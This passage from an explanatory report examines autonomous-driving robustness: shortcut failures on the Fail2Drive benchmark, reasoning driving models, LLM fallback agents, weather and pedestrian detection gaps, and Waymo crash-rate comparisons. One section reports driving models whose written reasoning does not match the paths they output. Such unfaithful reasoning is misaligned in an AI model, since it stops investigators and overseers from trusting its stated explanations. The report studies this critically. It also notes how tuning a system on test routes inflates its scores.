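Average success fell from 63 to 48 per cent. The average relative fall, or generalisation gap, was 22.8 per cent. Orion had the smallest gap but failed on nearly half of the familiar routes, so a small gap is not always a good sign. PlanT 2.0 had the largest gap even though it used no camera images, so poor perception cannot be the whole explanation.

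Gerstenecker and colleagues sorted the new scenarios into four groups and looked more closely at the four strongest models: HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0. The scores below are the harmonic mean of success rate (SR) and driving score (DS), 2 × SR × DS / (SR + DS), which is low if either is low.

| What is new | Examples | Average relative fall | Average score on unfamiliar routes |
|---|---|---|---|
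| The behaviour required | Waiting at a fully blocked road, staying behind people on foot | 53.6% | 39.4 |
| An obstacle to steer around | Unfamiliar objects, altered roadworks, oddly parked cars | 33.6% | 40.8 |
| The reason to slow down or stop | Animals, partly covered stop signs, a braking car without brake lights | 7.2% | 76.4 |
| An irrelevant detail | Roadworks off the car's path, a crowd on the pavement | 4.4% | 86.4 |

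### What the models relied on

In the most extreme scenario, a large wall blocks the road, and the car has to stop and wait 60 seconds for it to disappear. Most of the walls carry a full-size photograph of a road. All four models scored around 100 on the familiar routes and 0 in this scenario. In one run, SimLingo planned a path along the road in the photograph and even reported a vehicle in it. Such a photograph can fool cameras, but TransFuser++ has lidar, which measures the wall as a flat surface. PlanT 2.0 doesn't use images at all, so the photograph cannot explain its failure. The training data could explain all four failures more simply. Its obstacles could always be passed, so it contained no examples of a driver stopping at a blocked road and waiting.

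Learned driving systems scored worse in tests that blocked the road with ordinary trucks, vans or hay bales. PlanT 2.0's score fell by 69.5 per cent, even though it was given the exact position of every object. TransFuser++ had the smallest fall, at 26.7 per cent, but in one case it detected a vehicle across the road and still planned to drive on at full speed.

The roadworks scenarios show a shortcut most clearly. PlanT 2.0 scored 100 on the standard CARLA roadworks. When the team took away the cones and left the large warning sign standing in the lane, it scored 0. In another scenario, the team placed a single mailbox on the centre line, where it blocked nothing, and PlanT 2.0 made a wide swerve around it, probably because it stood where a cone would. The model had connected the manoeuvre with small objects in a certain place and not with whether its lane was free. TransFuser++ depended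 on a different cue. Its score was only 33 on the standard roadworks and fell to 0 when the team removed the main warning sign. SimLingo, which uses only a camera, fell from 76 to 56 in the same test, so Gerstenecker and colleagues suspect that TransFuser++ had learned the lidar pattern of CARLA's roadworks. (Nobody has published a test like this for the Waymo cars that drove into freeway roadworks, so it is unknown whether they depended on a similar cue.)

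Unfamiliar obstacles were even harder. With large objects in the lane, clearly visible in both the camera images and the lidar data, TransFuser++ scored 23 and the other three scored between 11 and 12. In one example, the lidar points clearly outline the obstacle, but TransFuser++ draws no box around it. Many of these objects came from the same collection as CARLA's standard ones, so unusual graphics are probably not the main cause of the low scores.

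When a group of pedestrians is walking ahead in the lane, a car should slow down and stay behind them or overtake with care. In this test, SimLingo's score fell from 98.5 to 19.7, and it hit someone in 87 per cent of the runs. It did slow down, so it had detected something ahead, but it came too close. Other models also hit pedestrians who paused. SimLingo can describe its driving in words, and here it often reported following a car or cyclist that did not exist. This is a failure of comprehension more than of perception, and the descriptions made it easier to find.

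Some shortcuts affected perception. When a car was parked at an odd angle, HiP-AD and TransFuser++ often drew its bounding box at CARLA's standard angle, though they sometimes avoided the car anyway. Detectors handled deer and zebras better than pigs and crocodiles, apparently because the taller animals' legs look a little like a person's. In one image, HiP-AD drew a pedestrian box around an animal's legs.

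### What carried over

The models did much better when the right response was to slow down. Three of the four were unaffected by snow, stickers or other textures covering part of a stop sign. SimLingo's stop-sign infractions rose from 6 to 33 per cent of runs, but it still recognised the signs. It stopped too far from the line, which CARLA penalises but would be fairly harmless on a real street.

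Ignoring irrelevant things was also easier than producing new behaviour. The models mostly drove past roadworks on the other side of the road, crowds on the pavement and pictures of children on advertisements, although SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 drove about 10 per cent slower. These results are less impressive than they look, because a model that keeps driving by default will do well in such tests but will also drive into a wall.

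Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to simulation, because CARLA only roughly resembles the real world, but they argue that robustness in CARLA is necessary for robustness on real roads. That is debatable, since a system trained on real streets could fail in CARLA just because the graphics are unfamiliar. The models had also learned from a small set of standard scenarios, and commercial systems have presumably met many more kinds of roadworks, so 22.8 per cent is not an estimate for a robotaxi. The 100 pairs are divided among 17 kinds of scenario, about six for each, so a score of 0 or 100 on one kind rests on few routes. The tests do establish that a model can score 100 on roadworks without having learned not to drive into them.

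### Do broadly trained models do better?

Ed Olson of May Mobility thinks the way to handle rare situations is to build a system that can reason about them, and many researchers now build driving models with that aim. A vision-language-action model starts from a network trained on huge collections of images and text. Engineers then train it further to output a driving path, and some versions write out their reasoning first.

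There is a strong theoretical case for such models. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a ball rolling into the street. A model with general knowledge can infer that a child may follow, and can slow down before any child is visible. Its training data probably also includes pictures of pigs, hay bales and armchairs, even if no driving dataset does. Such a system would still be narrow AI, but it might be much less brittle.

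Fail2Drive does not clearly support this. SimLingo, which has this kind of broad training, had a larger gap than HiP-AD or TransFuser++. Newer models have scored higher without using written reasoning. Ling and colleagues list BridgeDrive, a planner that uses cameras and lidar, at 95.0 per cent success on familiar routes and 75.0 per cent on unfamiliar ones. Its unfamiliar score is 14 percentage points above the best in the original study, but its relative fall of 21.1 per cent is almost the same as TransFuser++'s. However, TransFuser++ failed 1.8 times as often on unfamiliar routes as on familiar ones, while BridgeDrive failed five times as often. TFv6, the model from *LEAD*, drops from 93.3 to 70.7 per cent. BevAD, which uses only cameras, has a smaller relative fall of 17.6 per cent, from 83.3 to 68.7. Progress on familiar routes has clearly helped on unfamiliar ones, but a model that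 scores very high on familiar routes can still do much worse on unfamiliar ones.

Ling and colleagues also tested whether writing text helps SimLingo drive. They ran it repeatedly on the 220 routes of Bench2Drive, with and without its written output. The text improved driving on 14.5 per cent of routes, worsened it on 23.6 per cent and had no clear effect on the rest. They then trained a very small additional network to switch the text on only when it was likely to help, which raised success from 67.3 to 76.2 per cent. The complexity of the scene was a poor guide to when text would help. On Fail2Drive's unfamiliar routes, the switch raised success from 55.0 to 59.0 per cent, but results on familiar routes also improved, so the gap between the two hardly changed.

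### Models that don't follow their own reasoning

*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that reasoning models cope better with rare situations, but also gives a reason to doubt that the written reasoning is responsible. The team's dataset, KITScenes LongTail, contains 1,000 real scenes recorded over two years, including road closures, accidents, roadworks, bad weather and high-speed overtaking. The team scored each planned path from 0 to 10 by comparing it with reference paths. A path like an expert's scores up to 10, one at the wrong speed up to 7, and one that is safe but ignores the navigation instruction up to 4. Leaving the road scores 1 and crashing scores 0.

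None of the models had trained on the dataset. Three that don't write out reasoning averaged between 2.7 and 3.5. Four driving models that do scored 3.1, 3.9, 4.7 and 5.1, and NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 scored highest. The reasoning models mostly scored higher, but the weakest did worse than two of the older designs. The models also differ in age, size and training data, any of which might account for the difference.

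Wagner and colleagues then compared the models' written reasoning with their planned paths. A model might write that the right side of its lane is closed, so it will slow down and steer slightly left, and then output a path that goes straight ahead at constant speed. The team used a text classifier to extract the steering and acceleration actions from the reasoning, then checked them against the path. None of the ten models, which included general-purpose ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5, produced paths that matched every stated action in more than half of the scenes. Alpamayo 2, the best planner, did so in only 14 per cent. The standard is strict because it covers four actions. If each matched 80 per cent of the time independently, all four would match in only 41 per cent of scenes. But Alpamayo 2's average for single actions was only 56 per cent.

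For eight of the ten models, the written plan was usually better than the path. Those eight scored higher when the team used a simple model of vehicle motion to turn their written actions into a path. When AutoVLA's written plan and path disagreed and one was better, it was the written plan 86 per cent of the time. The two Alpamayo models were the exceptions, and for Alpamayo 2 the figure was only 38 per cent.

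A further experiment suggests that the reasoning models' advantage comes more from what they learned in training than from what they write while driving. When the team removed the reasoning from four models, their scores barely changed, and three improved slightly. When the team made the two Alpamayo models write nonsense, their paths got only moderately worse.

Wagner and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is more useful for auditing than people assume, because it often contains a better plan. That may be true for an engineer who wants to improve the model. But an investigator looking into a crash needs to know why the car did what it did, and the written reasoning cannot explain that if the car's path does not depend on it.

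The study scored paths against recorded scenes without letting the models drive. Its scores had a correlation of 0.59 with driving scores from closed-loop tests, so they account for about a third of the variation in those scores. That is better than the usual distance measure, which had a correlation of 0.45 in absolute value, but it is still a weak basis for predicting crashes.

The *nuReasoning* study supports the same conclusion with a cleaner comparison. Huang and colleagues trained versions of one model on the same clips, with and without human-checked labels that describe the scene, explain the driver's decision and judge alternatives. The labels raised the planning score from 65.0 to 73.1 out of 100, even though the model generated no text while planning. A version that wrote out its decisions scored 70.2, compared with 70.9 for a matching version that did not. Writing them out also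 increased the time per scene from 0.2 to 1.7 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 24 metres. This test was also open-loop, and half of the main part of its score measures similarity to the recorded human driver.

Even with broad training, this model still depended on its training data. A version trained on NAVSIM, another collection of real driving, scored only 52.6 on the *nuReasoning* scenes, more than 12 points below the version trained on those scenes without the extra labels. Different sensors may explain part of the gap. On Waymo's rare-event clips, *NativeDrive* (2026) reports a test score of 7.86 out of 10, the highest among the methods it lists that don't use reinforcement learning. That is only 0.11 points above a version trained to output only actions.

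These models may not even react to people in the way their scores suggest. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, edited 246 recorded scenes with a pedestrian nearby and checked how the planned paths changed. Where the pedestrian was on the planned path, only 1.9 per cent of the responses were genuine avoidance, and the median change in clearance was at most 3 centimetres for every model. Some models appeared safe mainly because their planned paths were short. A model driving in a closed loop might still brake later, but a good average score doesn't show that it will.

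### Using a language model as a backup

Large models have produced more convincing gains when they choose between manoeuvres and leave the detailed steering to other software. *AutoAgent0* (2026) supplements an existing driving model, without retraining it, with extra detectors that check the scene and fixed rules that reject paths that look unsafe. If no path passes, Claude Opus 5 picks a manoeuvre such as waiting, reversing or going around. The rules check each new proposal, and Claude can revise it if it is rejected.

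| System | Success on familiar Fail2Drive routes | Success on unfamiliar routes | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 | 74.0% | 52.7% | 28.8% |
| SparseDriveV2 with AutoAgent0 | 85.7% | 81.0% | 5.5% |
| BridgeDrive | 95.0% | 75.0% | 21.1% |
| BridgeDrive with AutoAgent0 | 95.3% | 85.3% | 10.5% |

AutoAgent0 at least halved the relative fall for both models, to well below BevAD's 17.6 per cent. The team added the parts to SparseDriveV2 one at a time. Averaged over all routes, the rules alone cut collisions from 0.445 to 0.095 per route, but success fell from 63.4 to 60.0 per cent because the car often stopped and stayed there. Better detection raised success to 74.0 per cent, and recovery with the language model raised it to 83.4. The language model's choices mattered, because success was only 73.0 per cent when manoeuvres were picked at random. Recovery with the language model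 also raised collisions from 0.050 to 0.145 per route, since a car that tries to get past a blockage has more chances to hit something.

This is probably the best evidence so far that general knowledge makes a driving system less brittle. It comes from a simulator, though, and each recovery decision takes seconds. That might be acceptable for a car stopped behind a fallen tree, but it is far too slow for one approaching a child. Yu and colleagues describe this conflict between slow reasoning and fast control as unresolved.

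*ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines driving models with hand-designed skills, such as passing an obstacle and returning to the lane, and uses a small vision-language model to propose which task the car should take on. The full system succeeded on 60 of 62 familiar routes, but on only 50 when decision trees replaced the language model. One skill can handle many kinds of obstacle because it relies on the free space around an object rather than the object's name. Koopman's argument about endless rare cases leaves out this kind of fix.

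The system's results on Fail2Drive also show how quickly a test of unfamiliar situations becomes less reliable once developers use it to improve a system. Before the team had used Fail2Drive to revise the system, the system raised SimLingo's average success over both halves of the test from 67.2 to 80.0 per cent. After coding agents had studied its runs on some of the routes and revised the skills, average success was 92.0 per cent. The 80.0 per cent result measures how well the system copes with new situations, but the 92.0 per cent result also reflects preparation for the test, which Fail2Drive's rules against training on its scenarios are meant to prevent.

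None of these comparisons includes commercial robotaxi software. A company could run the same kind of test on its own system by replaying a stretch of roadworks with the cones removed, but an outsider would need access to the software.

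## How accuracy changes with light, weather, place and person

Without access to the software, outsiders usually have to rely on published accuracy figures. Most of these are averages over very different circumstances.

### What an average hides

Suppose that 99.9 per cent of a system's inputs are ordinary and it is right on 99.9 per cent of them. On the remaining 0.1 per cent, it is right half the time. Its overall accuracy is

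0.999 × 99.9% + 0.001 × 50% = 99.85%

The rare inputs are one in a thousand, and the system gets about half of them wrong. They lower average accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points but produce a third of all the errors.

In general, if circumstance c makes up a share w_c of the cases and the system's context accuracy there is a_c, then

overall accuracy = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + …

The mix of inputs can change while the system stays the same. If the rare inputs grow to 5 per cent of the total, perhaps because a robotaxi company has expanded to a snowier city, overall accuracy falls to 97.4 per cent and errors become about 17 times as common. A company can also raise its average accuracy without improving the system, by adding easy daytime miles.

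When two fleets meet different shares of their pedestrians at night, the fleet that is better both by day and at night can still have the lower average. Suppose fleet A detects 99 per cent of pedestrians by day and 90 per cent at night, while fleet B detects 98 and 85 per cent. If A meets half of its pedestrians at night and B meets only a tenth, A detects 94.5 per cent overall and B detects 96.7 per cent. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

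The hardest conditions often make up a tiny share of the test data, as they did in NVIDIA's. In *WaymoQA* (2025), a set of questions about driving scenes for testing vision-language models, 3.9 per cent of the questions concern dawn or dusk and 1.5 per cent concern dark nights. If a model's accuracy on dark nights fell by 20 percentage points, its overall accuracy would fall by only 0.3 points.

Differences in how common a disease is at each hospital can inflate a diagnostic network's test score. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. They scored it by the probability that it would rank a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without. It scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but 0.815 on X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana. About 34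 per cent of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 per cent of those from the National Institutes of Health, so ranking the X-rays by source alone would have scored 0.861. The network could recognise the source almost perfectly, and this shortcut, which was no help in Indiana, probably accounted for part of its higher score.

### Darkness, rain, snow and fog

The most detailed figures on weather come from research detectors, which are neither driver-assistance systems nor complete automated driving systems (ADS). *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) tested camera detectors trained on clear daytime scenes. In one comparison, average precision fell by 25 per cent in rain, 23 per cent in snow and 53 per cent at night, but much less in fog. The detectors had not trained on any of these conditions, so the results reflect unfamiliarity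 as well as poor visibility. A detector trained on plenty of night driving should lose less precision at night.

Average precision also covers every confidence threshold, but a car on the road uses a particular one, and rain can push a real pedestrian's score below it. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines whether a separate threshold for each kind of weather can recover these missed detections, and how many false alarms this adds. It also notes that test sets of real bad weather are small, with one containing only 101 foggy images.

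In simulated driving, weather can change the kind of mistake as well as the number. *Safe2Drive* (2026) tested two models in 100 scenarios: SimLingo, which uses only cameras, and the model from *LEAD*, which also has lidar and radar. On clear days, SimLingo hit kerbs, barriers or other fixed parts of the road on 6 of 34 routes, and the *LEAD* model did so on 9. On stormy nights, SimLingo hit them much more often and also strayed out of its lane. The *LEAD* model had no such increase, but bad weather caused it other problems. *Safe2Drive* attributes the difference mainly to the sensors. This is plausible because lidar supplies its own light, but the models also differ in other ways.

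For the same reason, the 53 per cent fall at night is a poor estimate for a robotaxi, which typically combines cameras with lidar and radar.

### Children, skin tone and reflective clothing

Accuracy also varies with who is crossing the road. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight research pedestrian detectors on four datasets. On average, they missed children 20.14 percentage points more often than adults, and the gap was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset.

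Size probably explains much of the gap between children and adults. A 1.2-metre child 20 metres away looks as tall in an image as a 1.8-metre adult 30 metres away. An engineer could check this explanation by comparing children and adults who fill the same number of pixels. Even if this comparison showed no gap, the car would still detect a child later than an adult standing in the same place.

The evidence on skin tone is older and less consistent. According to the summary in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), one study found that early neural detectors missed people with darker skin more often, especially at night. Another found a similar gap in what were then state-of-the-art designs. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* suggests that newer networks may depend less on the few pixels of exposed skin, because they can take in the whole person. These studies all used cameras, so they provide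 little evidence about cars that also have lidar.

Driver assistance has been tested in complete cars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is a research group funded by US insurers. Its *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) cites earlier IIHS research, which found that automatic emergency braking for pedestrians reduces pedestrian crashes by 27 per cent overall but makes almost no difference on dark roads. About 77 per cent of US pedestrian deaths in 2023 happened at night, so the technology helps least in the conditions where most pedestrians die.

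For the 2025 study, IIHS drove three 2023 models at 25 mph (40 km/h) towards an adult-sized dummy crossing a dark track. The dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective jacket, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. The researchers left the crossing unlit, or lit it to 10 lux (a unit of illumination) or the federally recommended 20 lux. The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84 per cent of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88 per cent. The Subaru Forester hit it only once. When the dummy wore reflective strips, which resemble those on road workers' clothing, neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed down.

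Clothing and lighting also interacted unexpectedly, according to the full press release, which AutoInformed reprinted. With no street lighting or only 10 lux, the Mazda slowed much more for the reflective jacket than for black clothes, but at 20 lux it slowed less. The Honda did better with white clothes at 10 lux than at 20. A tester who varied only the clothing or only the lighting would not have found these patterns. The Honda had previously earned an "advanced" rating in IIHS's night test, but the dummies in that test wore black shirts and blue trousers.

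AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) found that these systems had improved in the dark but still often failed. The American motoring association tested four cars at 40 km/h on an unlit track, running each car five times in each condition. In 2019, earlier versions of the same models had hit the pedestrian dummy in every night run. The newer cars avoided it in 12 of 20 runs: the Toyota Camry in all five, the Tesla Model 3 in four, the Honda Accord in two and the Chevrolet Malibu in one.

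During the day, the Accord stopped in all ten runs, whether the dummy wore ordinary or high-visibility clothing. At night, with high-visibility clothing, it gave no warning and hit the dummy at full speed in all five runs. The Camry avoided the dummy in all five. Five runs is a small sample, since a car that succeeds 40 per cent of the time would fail all five about 8 per cent of the time. But the Accord's and CR-V's results together are hard to attribute to chance.

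Koopman's team had traced a similar problem with yellow clothing to missing training data. The cause of the problem in the IIHS study is unknown, but David Kidd, who wrote the study, thinks the moving strips probably confused the sensors.

### Are driverless cars worse at dusk?

For ADS, much of the public evidence comes from crash reports. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) reported that ADS were safer than human drivers in most situations, but that their crashes were 5.25 times as likely at dawn or dusk and 1.99 times as likely when turning. The study has strongly influenced how people describe the weaknesses of driverless cars, but its data support a narrower conclusion.

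Abdel-Aty and Ding matched each of 548 crashes of ADS-equipped cars in California with five crashes of human-driven cars at the same or a similar place, day and time. They estimated how strongly each condition was associated with the ADS crashes. The resulting odds ratios compare ADS crashes with human-driven crashes and don't use the miles driven in each condition.

A simple example shows why this matters. Suppose that over the same miles, human drivers have 90 crashes by day and 10 at dusk, while driverless cars have 9 by day and 5 at dusk. The odds ratio for dusk is

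(5 ÷ 9) ÷ (10 ÷ 90) = 5

The driverless cars still have half as many crashes at dusk as the human drivers. The ratio is high because their advantage is even larger by day.

The dusk result also rests on very few crashes. The supplementary tables from Abdel-Aty and Ding show that 2.55 per cent of the 548 ADS crashes, or about 14, happened at dawn or dusk, compared with 4.89 per cent of all the human crashes. These raw figures give an odds ratio of about 0.5, while the published ratio is 5.25. The tenfold difference must come from the matching and the other variables in the model. Since the crashes were matched by time of day, most crashes in a matched group probably happened in the same light. The estimate then depends on the few groups in which the light differed, or in which a police officer and a company classified the same twilight differently.

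For turning, the raw shares are almost equal, at 10.8 per cent of ADS crashes and 10.5 per cent of human ones. In the wider dataset, a person was sometimes driving the ADS-equipped car when it crashed, including in 72 per cent of the crashes where it ran into the back of another vehicle. Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest that changing light interferes with sensors and that complex turns expose a lack of situational awareness. Both ideas are reasonable, but researchers can't test them with crash reports like these.

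*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares federal reports of driverless-car crashes with a national sample of police-reported crashes. Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path made up a smaller share of the driverless crashes, between 0.23 and 0.46 times the share for human drivers. Jang used a language model to classify the written reports, and it chose the right crash type in only 74 per cent of the cases that could be checked. However, the model would have had to miss more than half of the turning crashes to explain the whole difference.

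The two studies may both be right. Jang looked only at driverless operation and one kind of turn, while Abdel-Aty and Ding included all turns, as well as cars under test. Neither study shows how often an ADS crashes per turn or per mile at dusk.

### Waymo's record by city and type of crash

Waymo publishes its mileage, so others can calculate crash rates. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 per cent fewer with a serious injury or death. The table gives injury crashes per million miles in each city.

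| City | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% fewer |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% fewer |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% fewer |
| All | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

Most of the variation in the last column comes from differences in human drivers' crash rates. Waymo has a slightly higher crash rate in San Francisco than in Phoenix, but its percentage reduction is larger in San Francisco because the human benchmark there is more than three times as high. Comparing Waymo's Los Angeles crash rate with San Francisco's human benchmark would give a reduction of 87 per cent instead of 65 per cent.

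The differences by crash type are more informative about the driving itself. The next table compares Waymo's injury crashes with the number expected at the human rate.

| Type of crash | Expected | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% fewer |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
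| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% fewer |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% fewer |

The intersection figure is fairly strong evidence against a general weakness in turning, although it covers crossing traffic as well as turns. Front-to-rear crashes are now about half of Waymo's injury crashes, and in most of them another driver probably hit the Waymo. Jang found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars from all companies were far less likely than human drivers to have hit the vehicle ahead. Better driving by a driverless car can prevent only some of the crashes in which it is hit from behind, though a car that brakes abruptly for false alarms may cause a few.

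### How good is the human benchmark?

Waymo builds its benchmark from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles on surface streets, then gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. Because many crashes go unreported, it assumes that 32 per cent of human drivers' injury crashes are missing from police records. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82.

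The human benchmark is also open to criticism, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and many who drive old cars. An insurance study cited in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) suggests that the age of the cars makes little difference to the comparison. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than the overall driving population and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of the latest cars. A benchmark of sober, attentive drivers would be harder to beat, but nobody has reliable figures for how many miles such people drive in each city.

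Jang also points out that about half of driverless crashes involve an empty car, which has no passengers to injure. This accounts for about 42 per cent of the difference in how often driverless and human crashes cause an injury, so it makes Waymo's injury figures look somewhat better. But Waymo also reports 82 per cent fewer crashes in which an airbag inflates in any vehicle, and that measure depends much less on who is in the car.

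Independent research supports the overall conclusion, but with a smaller effect. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024 and counts crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police. Waymo had 68 per cent fewer such crashes than human drivers. The reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and only 35 per cent in San Francisco, while in Austin Waymo had 4 per cent more crashes. The study includes only 64 Waymo crashes in total, so the Austin result means very little. IIHS also warned that the federal reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion, partly because companies don't have to report their mileage.

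Even a simple trend in accidents can't be interpreted without mileage. Accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the fleet grew, while its crash rate per mile was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*.

A fair judgement about one context needs mileage for that context, for both kinds of driver:

relative risk in c = (ADS crashes in c ÷ ADS miles in c) ÷ (human crashes in c ÷ human miles in c)

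People also drive worse in the dark. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* cites US figures showing 17.83 per cent more fatal crashes after dark than by day, even though people drive far fewer miles at night. So an ADS that crashes twice as often per mile at night as by day may still be safer than a human at night. Comparing its night crash rate with the human average for all hours would make it look worse than it is. It would look better than it is if we compared its fair-weather crash rate with a human average that includes snow.

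Place can matter as much as light. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and other Waymo researchers describe the company's expansion from its early test areas in San Francisco to commercial service across the county. After the expansion, its cars spent more time in dense districts, where the expected human crash rate was more than 30 per cent above the county average.

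Waymo adjusts its benchmark for place but not for time of day, because its source for human mileage gives only annual averages. Without human mileage at dawn and dusk, nobody can use this benchmark to check Abdel-Aty and Ding's most striking result. The comparison also leaves out freeways, and none of the cities in it gets much snow.

### Total harm or the known weak spot?

People who accept all these figures can still disagree about what they imply. One side judges driverless cars by the total harm on the roads. Scanlon and colleagues stress the harm of delay, since about 108 people die on US roads every day. Abdel-Aty and Ding cite an estimate by the research organisation RAND that introducing automated cars only 10 per cent safer than the average driver could prevent about 600,000 US deaths over 35 years. When its fleet was driving over four million miles a week, Waymo calculated that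 it was preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days. On this view, holding back the cars because of a few strange failures would leave more people injured.

The other side argues that a good average does not excuse a weakness the company knows about. California's DMV acted on something like this view when it barred Waymo from freeways because its cars had entered roadworks. Potter notes that Waymo has relied on its overall safety record in earlier disputes. That record is a weak defence here because the comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, and a low crash rate at intersections does little to protect road workers.

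Often the two positions lead to the same decision. Suppose that over the same miles, human drivers would injure 100 people on ordinary roads and 5 in roadworks, while driverless cars would injure 20 and 8. Replacing all the human drivers would cut injuries from 105 to 28. Leaving roadworks to human drivers would cut them to 25. Someone who cared only about total harm should therefore also want the restriction, unless it caused more harm than it prevented, for example by sending passengers on longer routes through streets full of pedestrians. We don't know whether real robotaxis fit this example, because the incidents alone don't show how often human drivers enter the same closures.

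The disagreement is sharper when an operator can't avoid the weak context. No company, for example, can keep its cars away from children. Suppose driverless cars cut injuries to adult pedestrians from 90 to 10 but raised injuries to children from 10 to 15. Total injuries would fall by three-quarters, but children would bear extra risk to make adults safer. There is no evidence that this is happening, and Waymo's 93 per cent reduction in pedestrian injury crashes makes it unlikely. But Waymo does not break that figure down by age, so we can't rule it out.

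Scanlon and colleagues offer airbags as a precedent. Early designs could injure people sitting too close or in the wrong position, and by one estimate airbags had caused 320 deaths by the start of 2009. US regulators estimate that frontal airbags saved 50,457 lives between 1975 and 2017. The lives saved were a strong reason to keep airbags, but engineers also redesigned them to protect the people early designs had endangered.

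## Recognising the unfamiliar on the road and falling back safely

Engineers could redesign airbags once they knew whom the early ones endangered, but a driverless car also needs protection against dangers that nobody has foreseen. If its software can detect that something is wrong, the car can slow down, request help or stop, even if it doesn't understand the situation. MYCIN likewise gave a warning when a bacterium was missing from its rules.

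### From detection to a stop

Suppose a market tent has collapsed across a city street. The first safeguard is software that checks, before and during a trip, whether the map, the weather and the state of the sensors are within the ODD, the limits the company has set. Waymo's weather restrictions after its flood recall worked this way. But this check can miss the tent, which may have fallen on a calm, dry day when every listed condition still holds.

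Monitors that run alongside the driving software are meant to catch such cases. Some use the unfamiliarity scores described earlier. Others check for contradictions, such as lidar points from a solid surface where the camera network detects open road, or a vehicle that keeps departing from its predicted path. Checking for repeated departures from the predicted path might have helped with the towed pickup.

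The least disruptive response to an alarm is to slow down. At the braking rate assumed earlier, a car needs about 14 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only about 5 from 30 km/h. If the software still can't find a safe way past the tent, the car can send pictures and a question to a remote assistant, who answers or suggests a path. The ADS still drives the car. Because an answer takes seconds, this step can't prevent an imminent collision.

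The last step is a minimal risk condition. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told US Senator Edward Markey that a truck would pull safely off the freeway if nobody answered its request. Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, had five grades of response to malfunctions. In the mildest, the car finished its shift. In the second, it completed its trip and returned for repair. In the third, it pulled over. In the fourth, it slowed gradually while avoiding places such as intersections, and in the fifth, it stopped quickly in its lane.

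The term "minimal risk condition" is misleading. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the industry's definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, even if that risk is not the lowest available.

### The price of false alarms

A monitor that checks the scene ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in 100,000 raises a false alarm, the car has 0.36 false alarms an hour, or about one every three hours. A fleet of 3,000 cars, all driving, would have 1,080 an hour.

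In practice, false alarms would come in bursts, because consecutive checks cover almost the same scene. If a typical burst lasted two seconds, or 20 checks, the same rate would mean one burst every 56 hours. Engineers can also require several alarms in a row before the car reacts. This filters out brief false alarms but not lasting ones, and at 50 km/h the car travels seven metres during a half-second wait.

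As with the road-anomaly detectors, most alarms will be false if real danger is rare. Suppose that once in every 1,000 hours a car meets a situation that would end in a crash, and the monitor catches 90 per cent of these situations. Over 1,000 hours it raises 360 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 real ones, so only about 0.25 per cent of its alarms are real.

Whether the car should react depends on the costs. If p is the probability of a crash if the car carries on, a response is better than doing nothing when

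p > cost of the response ÷ harm it would prevent

Suppose a crash does 1,000 units of harm, and p is the probability of a crash if the car carries on. Stopping on a quiet street does 1 unit of harm and prevents the crash, so it is worthwhile when p is above 0.1 per cent. Stopping in a freeway lane might do 50 units, because another driver may run into the car, which raises the threshold to 5 per cent. Slowing down does perhaps 0.02 units and prevents half the harm of a crash, so it is worthwhile when p is above only 0.004 per cent. Since the car can also slow down, stopping is worthwhile only if it does better than slowing, which raises the thresholds for stopping to about 0.2 per cent on the street and 10 per cent on the freeway.

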